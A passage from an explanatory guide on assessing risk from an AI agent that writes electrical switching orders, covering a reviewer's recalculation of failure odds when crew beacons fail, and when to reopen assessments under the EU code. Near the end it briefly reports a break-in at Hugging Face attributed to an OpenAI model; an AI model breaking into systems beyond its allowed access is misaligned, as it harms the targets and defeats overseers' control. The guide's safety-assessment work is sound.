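| Independence test | With the old record frozen, the interlock blocked 60 varied bad orders out of 60 | Nobody tested what happens when the beacons fail, although the dispatcher and the interlock both rely on them |
| Estimate | 1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001 deaths a year | Assumes that the beacons always work, and that crews who have just moved are as likely to have an earth in place as any others |
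| Decision | Accept | Return for a beacon-failure test and a new estimate |

The reviewer can show how much the two assumptions matter. Suppose a crew's beacons are flat, or still in the van, on 2% of jobs. The screen and the interlock then fall back on the old record, so the dispatcher misses 90% of the bad orders and the interlock misses all of them. On the other 98% of jobs, the usual failure rates apply. The chance that both barriers fail is

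$$0.02\times 0.9\times 1+0.98\times 0.1\times 0.05\approx 0.023$$

If half of the crews that have just moved have no earth in place, the expected deaths are 0.023 × 0.5, or about 0.011 a year, which is eleven times the company's estimate. The beacons are still well worth having, because without them the same assumption would give 0.45 deaths a year.

The row also suggests a remedy. When a crew's beacons go silent, the interlock could block every stretch the crew might have reached, until the crew reports in. This would remove the shared weakness but leave some customers without power for longer, so the change needs its own entry in the log.

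### When to reopen the assessment

An approved assessment applies to the system as it was when the reviewer saw it. Under Measure 7.6 of the EU chapter, developers must update their reports when something seriously undermines their reasons for accepting the risk. Examples include changes in a model's capabilities, tools or use, and serious incidents or near misses. A developer making a deliberate change must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. Developers must also send the AI Office an update on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

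The type of change determines which part of the work to repeat first:

| Change | Example in the switching system | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | A new model version writes more convincing orders | Retest how often dispatchers catch a bad order |
| New tool | The agent can send messages directly to crews | Search for new hazards |
| New group of users | Contractors arrive who have no beacons | Recheck the independence tests and the assumptions about crews |
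| Incident or near miss | A line goes live onto a crew's earth | Look for a missing hazard before adjusting any probabilities |

If the company compares each version of the agent only with the one before, ten minor updates could add up to a significant change without anybody reopening the assessment. It should compare each version with the last one that went through a full assessment.

Warning signs are best chosen in advance, before anyone has a reason to explain them away. The company expects two bad orders a year, one from a stale record and one from the agent's own mistakes. It also expects the dispatcher to miss a tenth of them and the interlock to block 95% of those, which gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.19 blocked orders a year. If these estimates are right, the chance of two or more blocks in a year is less than 2%, so the company could commit to reopening the assessment if that happens.

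The EU chapter also counts an incident involving a "similar model" as a ground for an update, so OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face may have given its competitors a reason to review their own assessments. Companies can respond only to incidents they hear about. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

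When a developer that has signed the code reports a serious incident, it must describe the chain of events and later provide a root cause analysis. The AI Office can then compare what happened with the pathways in the developer's earlier report. If one of them matches, the developer may need only a better estimate or a stronger barrier, but if none does, it should repeat the search for hazards.
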